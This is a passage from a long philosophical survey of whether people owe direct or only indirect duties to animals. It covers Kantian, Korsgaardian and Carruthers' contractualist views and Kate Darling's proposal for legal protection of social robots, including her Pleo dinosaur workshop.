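A defender of Kant might justify the restriction by saying that food and freedom from pain matter because they keep people able to reason. Sebo argues that this would protect human beings very badly. If rational nature is the only end in itself, direct duties forbid only acts that insult reason, such as lying and mockery, or that damage what it physically depends on, such as chopping off someone's head. Chopping off a man's arm leaves his reason intact, whereas anaesthetic suspends it. We would then have a direct duty not to anaesthetise patients before surgery, but only an indirect duty not to amputate their limbs against their will. Sebo also rejects the reply that the arm is protected because it is part of a body that houses reason. On that reasoning, he says, a dog would have direct moral status just because he lived in a building with a human being.

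Kantians therefore face a dilemma. If only rational beings have direct moral status, then much of the harm people do to one another's bodies is wrong only indirectly. If rationality is just one way to have that status, animals may have it too.

The amputation case may prove less than Sebo thinks. Cutting off a man's arm against his will overrides his choice about his own body, so a Kantian can count it as an offence against his reason. A surgeon whose patient agrees to an anaesthetic respects that patient's choice. This answer does not work for people who cannot make such choices, including babies and some people with severe mental disabilities. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman suggests that infants count because they will become rational. Sebo replies that not all of them will, and that we do not let medical interns perform open-heart surgery just because they may one day be surgeons.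 The philosopher Laurence Thomas proposes that a severely disabled person lacks something he ought to have had. Sebo asks whether a rock would acquire moral status if someone injected it with a "rationality serum" that did not work. It seems much more natural to say that hurting a baby is wrong because the baby feels pain, and the same is true of a dog.

### Duties towards animals or regarding them

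Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, thinks that even if Korsgaard's argument succeeds, it establishes only duties regarding animals, not duties to them. Korsgaard accepts Kant's view that people bind one another through a moral law they share, and animals do not share it. In her 2018 book, she distinguishes two senses of owing a duty to someone. We may owe it to them because they are the authority who made the law, or because the law's content gives them a right. People owe duties to one another in both senses, but to animals only in the second.

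Müller thinks the second sense is exactly what Kant meant by a duty regarding something, because the only authority involved is the agent's own. Kant could even agree that a hissing cat "obligates" us, since its fear helps determine what a sympathetic person should do.

Korsgaard defends duties to animals by arguing that a universal law can protect those who could not have taken part in making it. She also thinks that other people's choices bind a person morally only because his own will commits him to respecting them. If his will also commits him to treating animals as ends, they can obligate him "through their natures", though not through their wills.

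Korsgaard seems to be right that her account goes beyond Kant's. By DeGrazia and Millum's test, a being has moral standing if people have obligations for its sake. For Korsgaard, a dog's pain counts because it is bad for the dog, whereas Kant cares about what ignoring the pain does to us. The two accounts therefore differ in substance, even if both hold that the duty gets its authority from the agent.

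Müller's other criticism, about how much weight these duties carry, is harder to answer. Korsgaard wants animals' claims to matter as much as people's. But if duties regarding animals bind us only because we must be consistent in what we value, they may be fairly weak. Someone committed to a vegetable garden, for example, should still abandon the weeding to help a person in need. One could reply that consistency is how we discover that animals matter, and that hurting them is wrong because of what it does to them. Korsgaard cannot easily say this, because she bases her account of value on what people commit themselves to when they choose.

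Müller recommends the more radical change of giving up the idea that a duty to another being requires a shared law. Kant himself derived many duties to others from the general aim of promoting their happiness, so Müller thinks the theory could survive without this requirement.

### Cholbi's alternative

Cholbi instead revises Kant's theory of value. Kant held that only a good will is good without condition, and that courage, wealth and even happiness are good only when a good will accompanies them. Courage, for instance, can make a criminal more dangerous. Cholbi points out that animal welfare fits neither category. A cheetah's life goes well when it hunts gazelles and defends its territory, whether or not anyone has a good will. He concludes that animal welfare is good for its own sake and can ground a direct duty.

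This is an imperfect duty, so people need not do everything that would promote animal welfare. Because animals lack the dignity of rational beings, Cholbi allows people to weigh consequences when deciding how to treat them, which Kantians refuse to do with persons. The duty alone might not forbid torturing a particular dog, since it lets people choose how to promote animal welfare. Weighing the consequences can justify that prohibition, because the dog's agony far outweighs the torturer's amusement.

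Cholbi's position resembles one that Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" and thought too minimal. That position forbids imposing even slight discomfort on an innocent person to spare 10,000 animals excruciating suffering. Cholbi also has to explain why what is good for cheetahs should give people a duty. He answers that Kantians can accept some values that do not come from rational choice, but many Kantians, including Korsgaard, adopted Kant's approach partly to avoid relying on such values.

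*Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* instead rejects the premise that animals are nonrational. Müller objects to proposals of this kind, arguing that dogs and pigs may have some autonomy but cannot act on a moral law they give themselves. If they could, they would also have moral duties.

### If cruelty had no effect on people

Nozick imagines someone who feels like snapping his fingers to music and knows that, by some strange causal connection, this will cause 10,000 contented, unowned cows to die in great pain. He need not see or hear them, and he takes no pleasure in their deaths, so snapping his fingers is unlikely to harden him. If he ought not to do it, the best explanation is that the cows matter. A defender of Kant could say that a man who knowingly carries on must already be callous, but it is hard to explain why this is callous if the cows' suffering does not count.

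If cruelty to animals changed neither people's sympathy nor the way they treat one another, Kant's explanation of why cruelty is wrong would fail, but the duties that Korsgaard, Cholbi and Sebo defend would remain. Korsgaard's would remain even if Müller is right that people owe these duties to themselves rather than to animals, because the duties depend on what people must value to be consistent and on whether animals can suffer. Evidence that cruelty makes people violent would be an additional reason not to torture a dog.

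## Carruthers' contractualist case against duties to animals

Peter Carruthers accepts that a dog's pain is as real as a human being's but denies that anyone owes the dog anything. Like Kant, he thinks that people have only indirect duties regarding animals, but he argues from contractualism, the view that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to, or could not reasonably reject. He made his case in a 1992 book, *The Animals Issue*, and revised it in an essay published in 2012 as *Against the moral standing of animals*. The essay's preprint has the same title as the book.

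### Rawls's and Scanlon's contracts

The agreement is hypothetical. Contractualists of this kind ask whether rational agents would accept a rule in certain ideal conditions. They don't claim that anyone ever made the agreement, or that people must keep to it because they promised. Carruthers applies two versions of the theory, by the American philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, so that his conclusion doesn't depend on the details of either.

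In Rawls's version, the agents choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own strength, intelligence, tastes or place in society. They choose out of self-interest, seeking things like wealth, happiness and power that they will want whatever else they want. Because they don't know whether they will be rich or poor, they can't rig the rules in favour of the rich. Carruthers extends this approach to morality as a whole. Boonin-Vail points out in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* that Rawls did not offer it as a complete theory of morality and thought it seemed to leave out how people should treat animals.

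In Scanlon's version, the agents know who they are. Moral rules are those that none of them could reasonably reject, given that they all want above all else to reach an unforced agreement. Each agent can veto a rule, but it would be unreasonable to do so on grounds that would let others veto every possible rule.

Carruthers adds that in both versions the agents may not appeal to moral beliefs they already hold. The contract is meant to explain where moral truths come from, so the agents cannot start from any. He acknowledges that some contractualists reject this restriction, which makes it much harder to tell what their theories imply about animals.

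### Why animals fall outside the contract

The main argument is short:

1. Moral rules are the rules that rational agents would agree on to govern how they behave.
2. Behind Rawls's veil, the agents choose out of self-interest, and each knows that he is a rational agent. They will therefore protect rational agents.
3. In Scanlon's version, rational agents would veto any rule that left them unprotected, but an animal has no veto.
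4. No animals are rational agents.
5. So animals have no moral standing, however much they suffer.

An animal lover might try to use her veto on the animals' behalf. *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the 1992 book, argues that other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, worship or have sex. If strong feeling justified a veto, they could reject any rule that left people free in these matters, and nobody would ever agree on any rules. People can reasonably insist on protection for their own lives and projects, because they can grant everyone else the same. The animal lover can still care about animals, just as someone can love architecture without thinking that buildings have rights.

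Carruthers sets a high standard for rational agency. In the essay, a rational agent must be able to govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and to think about what a whole community would gain or lose by adopting them. *Animals and Rational Agency*, another chapter of the book, grants that all mammals have beliefs and desires and that chimpanzees have beliefs about what others believe. One female chimpanzee, who knew that a larger male would take her food, started digging in the wrong place. When he pushed her aside to dig there himself, she ran back to where the food was.

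But the chapter finds no convincing case of long-term planning in animals. A captive red squirrel goes through the motions of burying a nut even on a solid floor, and dogs that bury bones never lay out food as bait for a cat. Chimpanzees that learned signs had not mastered tense, "if" or general rules. Newer research could overturn some of these claims without affecting the conclusion, because an ape that planned for next week might still be unable to compare one set of social rules with another.

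The book and the essay differ on animal minds. In the book, Carruthers denies that insects have beliefs, and in *Animals and conscious experience* he questions whether animals' experiences are similar enough to ours to be proper objects of moral concern. In the essay, he credits even bees and jumping spiders with beliefs and assumes that most animals have rich conscious experiences, including pain. His own theory of consciousness would probably deny such experiences to most species, and he explains in a footnote that he assumes them only because he thinks nothing important depends on it. In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, he argues that an animal whose states lacked conscious feeling could still be a proper object of sympathy, because the most basic mental harm is having a desire thwarted. The essay is the better test of his position because a critic cannot answer it by showing that animals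 feel pain.

Carruthers gives full moral standing to rational agents of any species. He says that rational Martians would have it, even if they were solitary and had no language, provided they could in principle understand a justification of how people treated them. The 1992 book also says that anything with full command of a natural language would count as a rational agent. *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes that philosophers have mostly approached the moral status of AI systems by asking whether they are sentient, although the best systems can now plan, reason and reflect on moral questions. On Carruthers' account, such a system's moral standing would depend instead on whether it is a rational agent. Fluent speech might not be enough to show that it is, because his argument from language assumes that speakers intend to change what others believe.

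### Two attempts to bring animals in

Regan proposed that the agents behind the veil of ignorance should not know their species, just as they do not know their sex or strength. An agent who might turn out to be a pig would want rules that protect pigs.

In the book, Carruthers concedes that people choosing moral rules could set aside the knowledge that they are human, but he thinks contractualism would then no longer explain what morality is or why anyone cares about it. On his view, people construct morality so they can live together, and evolution has given them a desire to justify themselves to others who can accept or reject the justification. Neither that purpose nor that desire gives them a reason to choose rules as if they might turn out to be pigs.

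The essay adds that the veil should hide only facts that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, and most people don't think species is irrelevant. This argument is weak on its own, since majorities have also thought that race was morally relevant. Carruthers therefore turns to Scanlon's version of contractualism, which can explain why race and sex are irrelevant. A woman can veto a rule that favours men because it disadvantages her, but no one with a veto has that reason to reject a rule that favours humans over dogs. Some people would veto a rule protecting dogs because it would burden them.

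Regan could answer that contractualism is wrong to give a veto only to those who can argue. Carruthers says that there is no moral standpoint outside the contract from which to make this complaint, but that will satisfy only someone who already accepts contractualism. Carruthers also tests moral theories partly by how well they fit our firmest moral convictions, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. By that test, anyone still deciding whether to accept contractualism may count its exclusion of animals against it.

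Another proposal is to appoint some of the contracting agents to speak for animals, as a lawyer might act for a pet dog when its late owner's will is in dispute. Carruthers objects that these representatives would have no reason to settle for less than equal rights, which is more than most people would accept. He also thinks that plants, mountains and ancient buildings could then have representatives. One could reply, following Feinberg, that a building has no good of its own to represent. Carruthers answers in his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)* that trees do have a good of their own, but a defender of the proposal could limit representation to beings that can suffer.

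His main objection is that the proposal is circular, because agents without moral beliefs would have no motive to appoint anyone to speak for animals unless they already thought animals deserved protection. This seems right if the agents may not rely on moral beliefs, but other contractualists are less strict. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, notes that Scanlon's theory leaves room for trustees, though Elmore would rather base duties to animals on the relationships people can have with them. Swanson (2011), in *Contractualism and the Moral Status of Animals*, rejects the assumption that animals cannot be contracting agents. Drawing on work by C. Tucker and C. MacDonald, Swanson argues that animals have the three characteristics that qualify a being to take part.

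### Infants and the senile

Babies, people with severe dementia and some people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot assess a system of rules either. If lacking rational agency is enough to exclude dogs, it seems to exclude these people too. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer used it to claim that contractualists cannot consistently deny standing to animals while granting it to all human beings.

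Carruthers answers with an argument from social stability. The contracting agents want to keep the peace, so they need rules that people can bring themselves to follow without brainwashing. Most people care about their children and aged relatives as much as about anything. If infants and the senile had no standing, the law would protect them only as it protects property, out of respect for the people who love them. The state could then harvest a senile man's organs for the public good as long as it compensated his family. The agents can foresee that families would fight this, so they should give all human beings standing.

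*Contractualism and Animals* explains why protection as property would not be enough. Suppose a man is trapped in a mine because someone's cherished Mercedes is blocking the entrance, and he will have to wait five days for the owner to move it. He may destroy the car to get out, even if his life is not in danger. The owner should accept that he acted reasonably, but no parent could accept the destruction of their child on the same grounds.

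Many societies have practised infanticide and remained stable. Carruthers replies that traditional and often religious beliefs sustained the practice, and that modern people examine such beliefs critically. He adds that many of these societies were close to starvation and usually let infants die instead of killing them. People who accept that infants have standing, he argues, might do the same if they had no alternative.

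Carruthers does not think the same argument protects dogs, although people love their pets too. He doubts that attachment to pets is part of human nature, and he thinks it is rarely as deep as attachment to relatives. Few people would take up arms to save a dangerous dog that the state had decided to put down. Some animal rights activists have used violence, but he says they act on moral beliefs, which the contracting agents may not take into account. This reply is less convincing, because the agents know the facts of human psychology, and if they want peace, it should not matter whether a threat to it comes from love or conviction. Carruthers could answer that otherwise any group might win rights for whatever it liked by threatening violence.

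The stability argument gives the agents a reason to protect infants whom somebody loves, but a rule that left out unwanted orphans might be just as stable. To cover them, Carruthers needs a further argument from the book, about slippery slopes. There is no sharp line between a baby and an adult or between forgetfulness and dementia, so if a rule gave people rights in proportion to their rationality, unscrupulous people would try to use it against those they considered stupid or deviant. The line between humans and animals is sharp, so he sees no such danger in excluding animals.

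### Offence to animal lovers

Most people are sure that some ways of treating animals are wrong, even if animals have no moral standing. Carruthers imagines turning a corner and finding teenagers who have doused a cat in kerosene and are about to set it alight. If a moral theory could not condemn them, that would be a strong reason to reject it.

Property rights give animals little protection, because they would let an owner batter his dog as freely as his car. Carruthers therefore considers whether cruelty is wrong because it distresses people who care about animals, but he concedes that this would cover only cruelty that other people cannot avoid seeing. He initially tells people upset by the thought of factory farms, "If it upsets you, don't think about it", as one might tell people who dislike the thought of other people's sex lives.

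Boonin-Vail argues that Carruthers cannot give this reply. An agent behind the veil does not know whether he will be an animal lover who can't help thinking about factory farms. He would lose more as a distressed animal lover than as a diner who had to eat tomato sauce instead of meat sauce, so he should reject factory farming even when nobody can see it. The same reasoning need not forbid private gay sex, because a gay man who could not have a sex life would lose far more than his disapproving neighbours would gain.

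The commentator Robinson objected that the agents cannot feel moral disgust at factory farms, since they have no moral beliefs, and that suffering upsets people less when it is out of sight. Boonin-Vail answers in *Reply* that the agents can still foresee that they may feel such disgust once the veil lifts. Carruthers' later essay would rule out this answer, since it forbids the agents to appeal to other people's moral beliefs as well as their own. But that restriction again requires them to ignore something they know about human psychology.

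Carruthers has a simpler reason for not relying on offence. He returns to Astrid, the astronaut who will never see another human being. In the essay she is a rich woman, tired of life on Earth, who has left without even a radio. Out of boredom, she starts using her cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out and be upset, yet what she does seems very wrong. In the book, Carruthers compares this with a case in which she throws darts at the Mona Lisa, which she owns. He is prepared to say that she does nothing wrong to the painting, though he regrets her philistinism. If the cat mattered only because people care about it, the two cases would be alike.

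### Lazy Jane and the character argument

Carruthers concludes that torturing the cat is wrong because of what it shows about Astrid. To support this, he needs other cases in which an act is wrong although it harms no one and violates no rights. In one, Astrid feeds her dead grandfather to the cat, although he had waived any claim over his corpse. The dead companion can also be a servant, so that beliefs about family duties don't influence our judgement. Carruthers argues that every culture has some way of honouring the dead, and that her act shows contempt for the dead man and perhaps for humanity.

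His other example is Lazy Jane, a doctor at a medical conference. She is drinking alone in a hotel bar when she sees a man collapse, apparently from a heart attack, and she goes on sipping her martini. The bar is full of other doctors who can see him, and they soon come to his aid, as she had every reason to expect. No harm results, and Carruthers thinks she violates no right, because the man could truthfully have said "Someone should help me" but not "Jane, in particular, should help me". He argues that she still acts wrongly, because what she does shows that she is callous.

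The example is persuasive, but it may not isolate character as well as he intends. Perhaps every doctor in the bar owed the man help until one of them gave it. If so, Jane failed in her duty to him, even though the others' help made her failure harmless. Jane is also callous towards a human being, whose suffering counts on any view. Someone could agree that her act reveals a defect of character and still ask why indifference to a cat is a defect if the cat does not count morally.

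Carruthers answers by asking what sort of people the contracting agents would want each other to be. They know that people often act on impulse or from habit, so they will want everyone to develop good dispositions as well as follow rules. They also know they will sometimes need help. They cannot give a person in need a right to help from everybody, because someone who had lost his wallet and needed his bus fare could then claim the full fare from every other person. They should agree instead that everyone must develop a general readiness to help others and to sympathise with their suffering. People who sympathise readily with one another will, at least in our culture, sympathise with animals too. A person who hurts a cat for amusement shows that she lacks the sympathy the agents require.

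This explains how Astrid can act wrongly although she will never meet anyone again. According to *Contractualism and Character*, the agents consider a trait's effects when they decide which traits to require. Everyone then has a duty to do their fair share by developing those traits, and Astrid has not done hers. Carruthers is therefore not predicting that she will mistreat people, but he does rely on a general claim about psychology, since he says cruelty is a bad trait only because it is likely to lead to cruelty towards people. As evidence, he cites in a footnote what an officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, a British charity, told him about the society's records.

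### Acting for the animal's sake

Carruthers separates a kind person's motive from the basis of her duty, and a defender of Kant can answer Schopenhauer in the same way. Someone who helps an injured dog acts for the dog's sake, and Carruthers says that this is what kindness consists in. But he holds that kindness is a virtue because kind people treat other human beings well.

Carruthers thinks this distinction also explains why so many people believe that animals have standing. They rightly act for the sake of animals, and when they reflect on this they conclude that animals matter for their own sake, a conclusion he calls an illusion.

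Boonin-Vail argues that the same must then be true of infants. The contracting agents give infants standing only because doing so is good for rational agents. Carruthers denies that this makes the infants' standing less real, because on a contractualist view a being has standing if the agents would have reason to adopt principles that grant it. But the agents also have reason to want people to treat animals as mattering for their own sake, so the standing of infants and animals is either real for both or an illusion for both. Wilson (2001), in *Carruthers and the Argument from Marginal Cases*, similarly proposes a two-tiered theory that would justify Carruthers in giving infants direct moral status, and then argues that it would give animals the same status.

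Robinson replied that the agents would still accept more restrictions on how people may treat infants than on how they may treat animals. Boonin-Vail agreed but pointed out that having fewer rights is different from having none.

Carruthers can still reply that the agents adopt a rule giving infants a claim against other people, whereas for animals they require only that people have a certain character. A kind person's motives don't give a dog a claim on her any more than a devoted gardener's motives give his roses a claim on him. The difference matters in practice, because the need to earn a living may excuse hurting a pig but not a baby. But Boonin-Vail is right that the agents' ultimate reason in both cases is the good of rational agents.

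### Farm-hands and laboratory technicians

Carruthers uses his character argument to condemn people who hurt animals for no reason, a trivial reason or fun. One of his examples is a driver who hits a dog and leaves it howling at the roadside because he is late for the hairdresser. But the argument does not rule out painless killing. Carruthers thinks that we sympathise with a dead person mainly because death has cut short their plans, and that animals have no long-term plans, so someone unmoved by an animal's painless death need not be cruel.

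He also thinks that almost any legitimate and non-trivial motive can excuse causing pain. Technicians who test detergents on animals and farm-hands whose work causes considerable suffering may stop feeling anything for the animals, but Carruthers sees no reason to think that they will be less kind to people. They are earning a living, which is a serious motive even if the work only gives the public cheaper meat or a new shampoo. He makes an exception for sport hunting, because he thinks hunters enjoy power and violent domination. If they only wanted the challenge of creeping up on a deer, they could photograph it instead of killing it.

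Carruthers' defence of farm-hands and technicians rests on separability, his claim that people can be indifferent to animal suffering without becoming indifferent to human suffering. He argues that most animals look and behave so differently from human beings that it is easy to keep the two attitudes apart, and says that the most brutal butcher can be a loving parent. Kant, by contrast, suspected that butchers' work hardened them, and one might expect the same of anyone who hurts animals every day. Carruthers offers no studies to support his claim, although data on slaughterhouses and crime could test it.

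White racists can also be indifferent to black people's suffering while treating other white people well. Carruthers replies that racists are wrong because they draw distinctions among people who all have standing. This explains why racism is unjust but doesn't dispute that indifference can be selective. Elsewhere, he argues that society should not withhold rights from the senile partly because people who learn to ignore their suffering may become insensitive to others. If racists can confine their indifference to one group of human beings, that danger is less certain than he suggests.

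Carruthers has to assume that a person's attitude to animals reflects their attitude to people when he condemns Astrid, but he has to deny this when he excuses the farm-hand. He says that the context makes the difference, because sympathy for animals is admirable only when it does not interfere with purposes that matter more directly. But a man who tortures cats on camera and lives on what his viewers pay him is also earning a living. Carruthers would presumably say that this is not a legitimate way to do so, but it is hard to see why on his theory, since the cats have no claim against the man and he may be perfectly kind to people.

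Boonin-Vail objects that most farm-hands could do other work, so they are choosing between one job and another. The contracting agents also have to decide which kinds of job a society should offer. If equally good jobs replaced those in factory farms, the only workers to lose out would be those who wanted to hurt animals, and the agents have no wish to encourage them. Customers have even less excuse, because someone who buys meat lasagne instead of vegetable lasagne gains only a little extra pleasure or convenience. Boonin-Vail compares a customer who could not bear to watch the animals suffer to a man who is too squeamish to murder his wife but can calmly hire someone else to do it.

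Robinson thought the agents had less to fear from people who are merely indifferent to animals than from people who are brutal to them. Boonin-Vail accepts this but points out that Carruthers also condemns the driver who is merely indifferent to a dog because he is late for the hairdresser. Carruthers could reply that the driver ignores a dog howling right in front of him, whereas a shopper is buying a packet of food, as nearly everyone around her does, so her choice may reveal very little about how she would respond to a person in distress. That reply would excuse her because factory farming is common and out of sight, so she would have less excuse in a society where most people had stopped buying meat.

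### A duty that depends on culture

In the book, Carruthers traces the link between attitudes to animals and attitudes to people to features of modern Western society, not to human nature. Many people keep pets and treat them as honorary humans, and most have little direct contact with other animals. Parents also use animals to teach morality, and a child's first moral lesson may be that it is wrong to pull out the cat's whiskers. Someone who grows up with such lessons and still tortures a cat has probably failed to learn something about people as well. But Carruthers says that in a society without these customs, people who slowly strangled a dog because they believed it made the meat taste better would not be showing cruelty.

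The essay keeps this example and describes our moral attitudes towards animals as a conventional part of our morality. The contracting agents have no reason to insist on a rule against cruelty to animals. People acquire the duty because their culture happens to raise children to connect sympathy for animals with sympathy for people.

In the book, though not in the essay, Carruthers argues that with millions of people starving, concern for animals diverts moral energy from beings who have standing. He withdraws his earlier reply to animal lovers because he recognises that distress at an animal's suffering, unlike distress at other people's sex lives, shows an admirable character. His new reply is "If it upsets you, think about something more important", and he wants "to roll back the tide" of popular concern with animal welfare. Boonin-Vail answers that opposing factory farming takes energy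 only because so many people accept it, whereas nobody has to campaign to persuade the public that murder is wrong.

Carvalho (2007), in *O estatuto moral dos animais em questão*, objects that Carruthers' theory gives animals too little protection. The theory allows most of the suffering that people cause to animals on farms and in laboratories, and the protection that remains could disappear. If people stopped keeping pets and parents found other ways to teach kindness, people's attitudes to animals might eventually reveal nothing about their attitudes to other people. Teenagers who set fire to a cat would then do nothing wrong, provided nobody else was upset. The theory gives people no reason to prevent this change, and Carruthers argues in his book for weakening the link between the two attitudes.

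## Darling's proposal to protect social robots, and rules adopted since

Kate Darling applied reasoning like Kant's to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a paper for the We Robot conference in 2012 that became a chapter of the book *Robot Law* in 2016. Darling (2012) asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto objects could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to the laws against animal abuse. She thought it premature to discuss robots with human-like thoughts or emotions, so she wrote about the robots of the time, which felt nothing, and the people who grew fond of them.

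### Attachment to robots and to animals

Darling starts by observing that people respond to some machines as if they were alive, even when they know they are not. In a shorter article with the same title, Darling describes a United States military test of a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. It lost a leg with each mine and dragged itself forward on the rest, until the colonel in charge called off the exercise as inhumane. Nobody had designed this robot to arouse feelings. Social robots imitate the sounds, movements and expressions by which people recognise emotion, so she expected them to have a much stronger effect. Her examples include Pleo, a toy dinosaur, and Paro, a robotic seal that nursing homes use to comfort patients.

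Knowing how a robot works doesn't prevent these reactions. Owners of AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, reported feeling guilty when they put it back in its box, and some took it out of the room before changing clothes. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) often put up a curtain to avoid being distracted by Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. These are mostly anecdotes, so they can't show how common such reactions are or how long they last. But they do suggest that an AIBO owner can feel guilty without believing that he owes the robot anything, which is relevant to Feinberg's claim that people's feelings about cruelty to animals are hard to explain unless people believe that they owe animals protection.

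Darling infers that laws protecting animals follow people's attachments more closely than they follow any consistent view about which animals can suffer. Many Americans strongly oppose killing horses for meat, and some American laws reflect this, although no biological difference between horses and cows justifies treating them differently. Early campaigns to save the whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. When someone holds a kitten by its tail, we may object because of the kitten's pain, but we may also simply dislike seeing a reaction that we associate with suffering. If society protects animals because people are attached to them, it may one day protect robots for the same reason.

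This is a plausible prediction but a weaker reason for passing a law. Someone who learns that the law favours horses over cows for no good reason may conclude that cows, rather than robots, deserve more protection. Attachment may also explain which animals people protect but not why they think any animal needs protection. Whale song, for example, may have moved people partly because it suggested that whales have feelings. Darling accepts that people might object to basing laws on sentiment. In the extracts from her paper published in the legal blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012), she calls her analysis descriptive and offers it as a basis for discussing what the law ought to be.

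### Darling's reasons for a law

Besides this prediction, Darling offers several reasons why protecting robots might be good for people. They depend on different facts.

One reason is that abusing a robot can distress people who are attached to it. A story about someone throwing an AIBO into a garbage can dismayed members of an online forum for AIBO owners. After Pleo, a robot dinosaur, went on sale in 2007, people posted videos of themselves "torturing" it. Some viewers were amused, while others accused the people in the videos of horrible cruelty. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Center, which Zuckerman wrote up in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, Darling asked whether abusing a robot might be a way of abusing the person who cares about it, especially someone who cannot tell it from a living creature. Suppose a visitor to a nursing home beats a robotic seal in front of a resident who believes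 it is alive. The resident may be as upset as if it were a real animal. Property law gives her no claim, since the home owns the seal, but the visitor has still wronged her. This reason covers only abuse that such people see or hear about, a limit Carruthers also conceded for offence to animal lovers.

Darling also gives a political version of this reason. If many people feel strongly that the law should protect robots and legislators ignore them, those people may become discontented or take matters into their own hands. In the extracts in *Silicon Rights*, she suggests that making the law reflect what people want may be worth doing where it is easy, though she doesn't expect anarchy otherwise. She also notes that some people think the law should shape preferences rather than follow them. On that view, strong public feeling would not be enough, and legislators would have to weigh the advantages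 and disadvantages for society as a whole.

Darling's second reason comes from Kant. She summarises his argument as "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons", and she thinks it extends logically to robotic companions. In the same sentence she writes that our actions towards non-humans "reflect our morality", so she combines the brutalization argument with the character argument, as Kant did in his lectures.

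Whether robot abuse causes cruelty or is only evidence of it matters for the law. In her talk, Darling mentioned that some American states investigate possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in the same household, and she asked whether robot abuse might also be evidence of deeper problems. If it were only evidence, forbidding it would not make anyone kinder and might deprive social workers of a useful warning. A ban would have to rest on the claim that abusing robots changes people for the worse, or else punish people for showing bad character. Darling did seem willing to judge people's character by how they treat robots. When a woman told her that she wouldn't mind torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person, Darling said yes. Tim Davies, who was in the audience, observed that this was an argument from virtue, whereas the law usually forbids acts because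 of their consequences.

The third reason concerns toddlers, who may think that kicking a robotic pet is no different from kicking a cat or another child. Parents stop a child from kicking the robot partly because it is expensive, but also because they don't want the child to learn to kick. They can do this at home, where they control both the child and the robot. Darling argues that a general law would discourage such behaviour elsewhere. It might also spare a child the sight of older children "torturing" a robot just like hers on the playground.

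This reason avoids Nozick's objection, since small children may not be able to tell a robot from a pet. But it supports a narrower rule. It gives adults a reason to stop children from kicking robots and to avoid kicking robots in front of them, but it gives a man who lives alone no reason not to smash his own. To extend the rule to him, Darling suggests that even well-informed adults may subconsciously blur the difference between the living and the lifelike. Critics dispute this use of the analogy with animals. She supports it with people's reactions to robots, but offers no evidence about how those people go on to treat anyone else.

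### The Pleo workshop

After writing the paper, Darling ran a workshop that became better known than the paper's legal argument. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) places it at LIFT, a technology conference, while Zuckerman describes the participants as legal scholars. The participants played with six Pleos, which are robot dinosaurs, and got attached to them. Darling then asked them to torture and kill one.

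The participants were horrified and refused. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, Darling then told them they could save their own dinosaur by killing somebody else's, but they still refused. Finally she said all the Pleos would be destroyed unless someone killed one. After much hesitation, a man came forward and struck one with a hatchet. Darling recalled that the room then fell silent for a few seconds, and that people seemed surprised by how strongly they had reacted.

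The workshop shows that a group of adults can be reluctant to destroy a toy they know feels nothing. But it was not an experiment, because it had no comparison group. An experiment might have randomly assigned some people to play with the robots first and others to receive them without playing with them, or given some people stuffed dinosaurs instead. Without such a comparison, the reluctance could have other explanations. People may hesitate to take a hatchet to an expensive object that belongs to someone else, or to be the first to do something violent in front of colleagues. Participants could also see what the others did, so the six groups' refusals are weaker evidence than six independent refusals would be.

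Andy Sellars, another member of the audience at the Berkman Center, thought Darling could have got the same result with stuffed animals and asked whether we would worry as much about people torturing those. She replied that the psychologist Sherry Turkle had found that children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. That finding is about children, and it doesn't show that the adults at the workshop would have found it easier to destroy a teddy bear. Darling later ran a controlled study with small insect-like robots.

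Even a well-controlled version of the workshop would have tested only the first part of her argument, that people feel for robots, and not whether hitting one makes a person crueller. Nobody checked how the man with the hatchet treated people afterwards, and he would be a poor example of cruelty because he was trying to save the other five dinosaurs.

Two other exchanges at the talk show how hard it is to say which treatment of robots should matter. Chris Peterson said he had spent much of his teens blowing up Furbies, a kind of furry talking toy, and asked whether this made him a sociopath. Darling jokingly excused him because Furbies are annoying. Jessa Lingel, a researcher at Microsoft, asked whether robots should also have labour protections, since people who overwork robots might come to treat human workers badly. Darling answered that there is no evidence that robots mind working long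 hours. But robots don't mind torture either, and if a rule is meant to protect human character, the relevant question is whether overworking a robot affects the person who does it.

### How the law would work

The paper calls the protections it considers "second-order rights". A robot would have them because protecting it serves human interests, not because it has interests of its own. People would therefore have only indirect duties regarding the robot, even though it had legal rights. The phrase can mislead, since a right usually belongs to someone whom others can wrong. But the law already gives rights to many non-human entities, and a legal right need not imply moral standing.

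Property law already protects a woman's robot dinosaur from strangers, but she may break it herself or invite her friends to do so. Second-order rights would remove that freedom. Darling compares them to the rules that prevent farmers from mistreating their chickens and pet owners from mistreating their dogs. She writes that owners can protect their own horses, but people may want other people's horses to be safe too.

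Such a law would need to define "social robot". Darling suggests an object with a body and some autonomous behaviour, designed specifically to interact socially with humans. She sees that this definition could be too broad, or too narrow because it leaves out machines that people become attached to by accident, like the robot in the minefield. It also excludes ordinary dolls, which do nothing by themselves, and chatbots, which have no body, although later rules on the abuse of human-like things have concerned both.

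"Mistreatment" is harder to define for robots than for animals. Darling expects lawmakers to settle many cases by analogy with animal abuse laws, but she thinks some will remain difficult, and she wonders what would count as a robot's "death". The analogy is of limited help because pain and injury are central to cruelty to animals, and a robot feels no pain. A court would need another test, such as whether the act looked cruel or whether the person meant it to be. An engineer who shoves a walking robot to test its balance does what a bully might do, but for a good reason. Erasing a robotic pet's memory involves no violence, yet its owner might find this worse than a broken leg. Whether such acts should count as mistreatment depends on the purpose of the law. The erasure matters if the law is meant to prevent distress. If the aim is to stop people from practising cruelty, both the erasure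 and the engineer's shove are probably harmless.

Darling also concedes that protecting robots would have costs:

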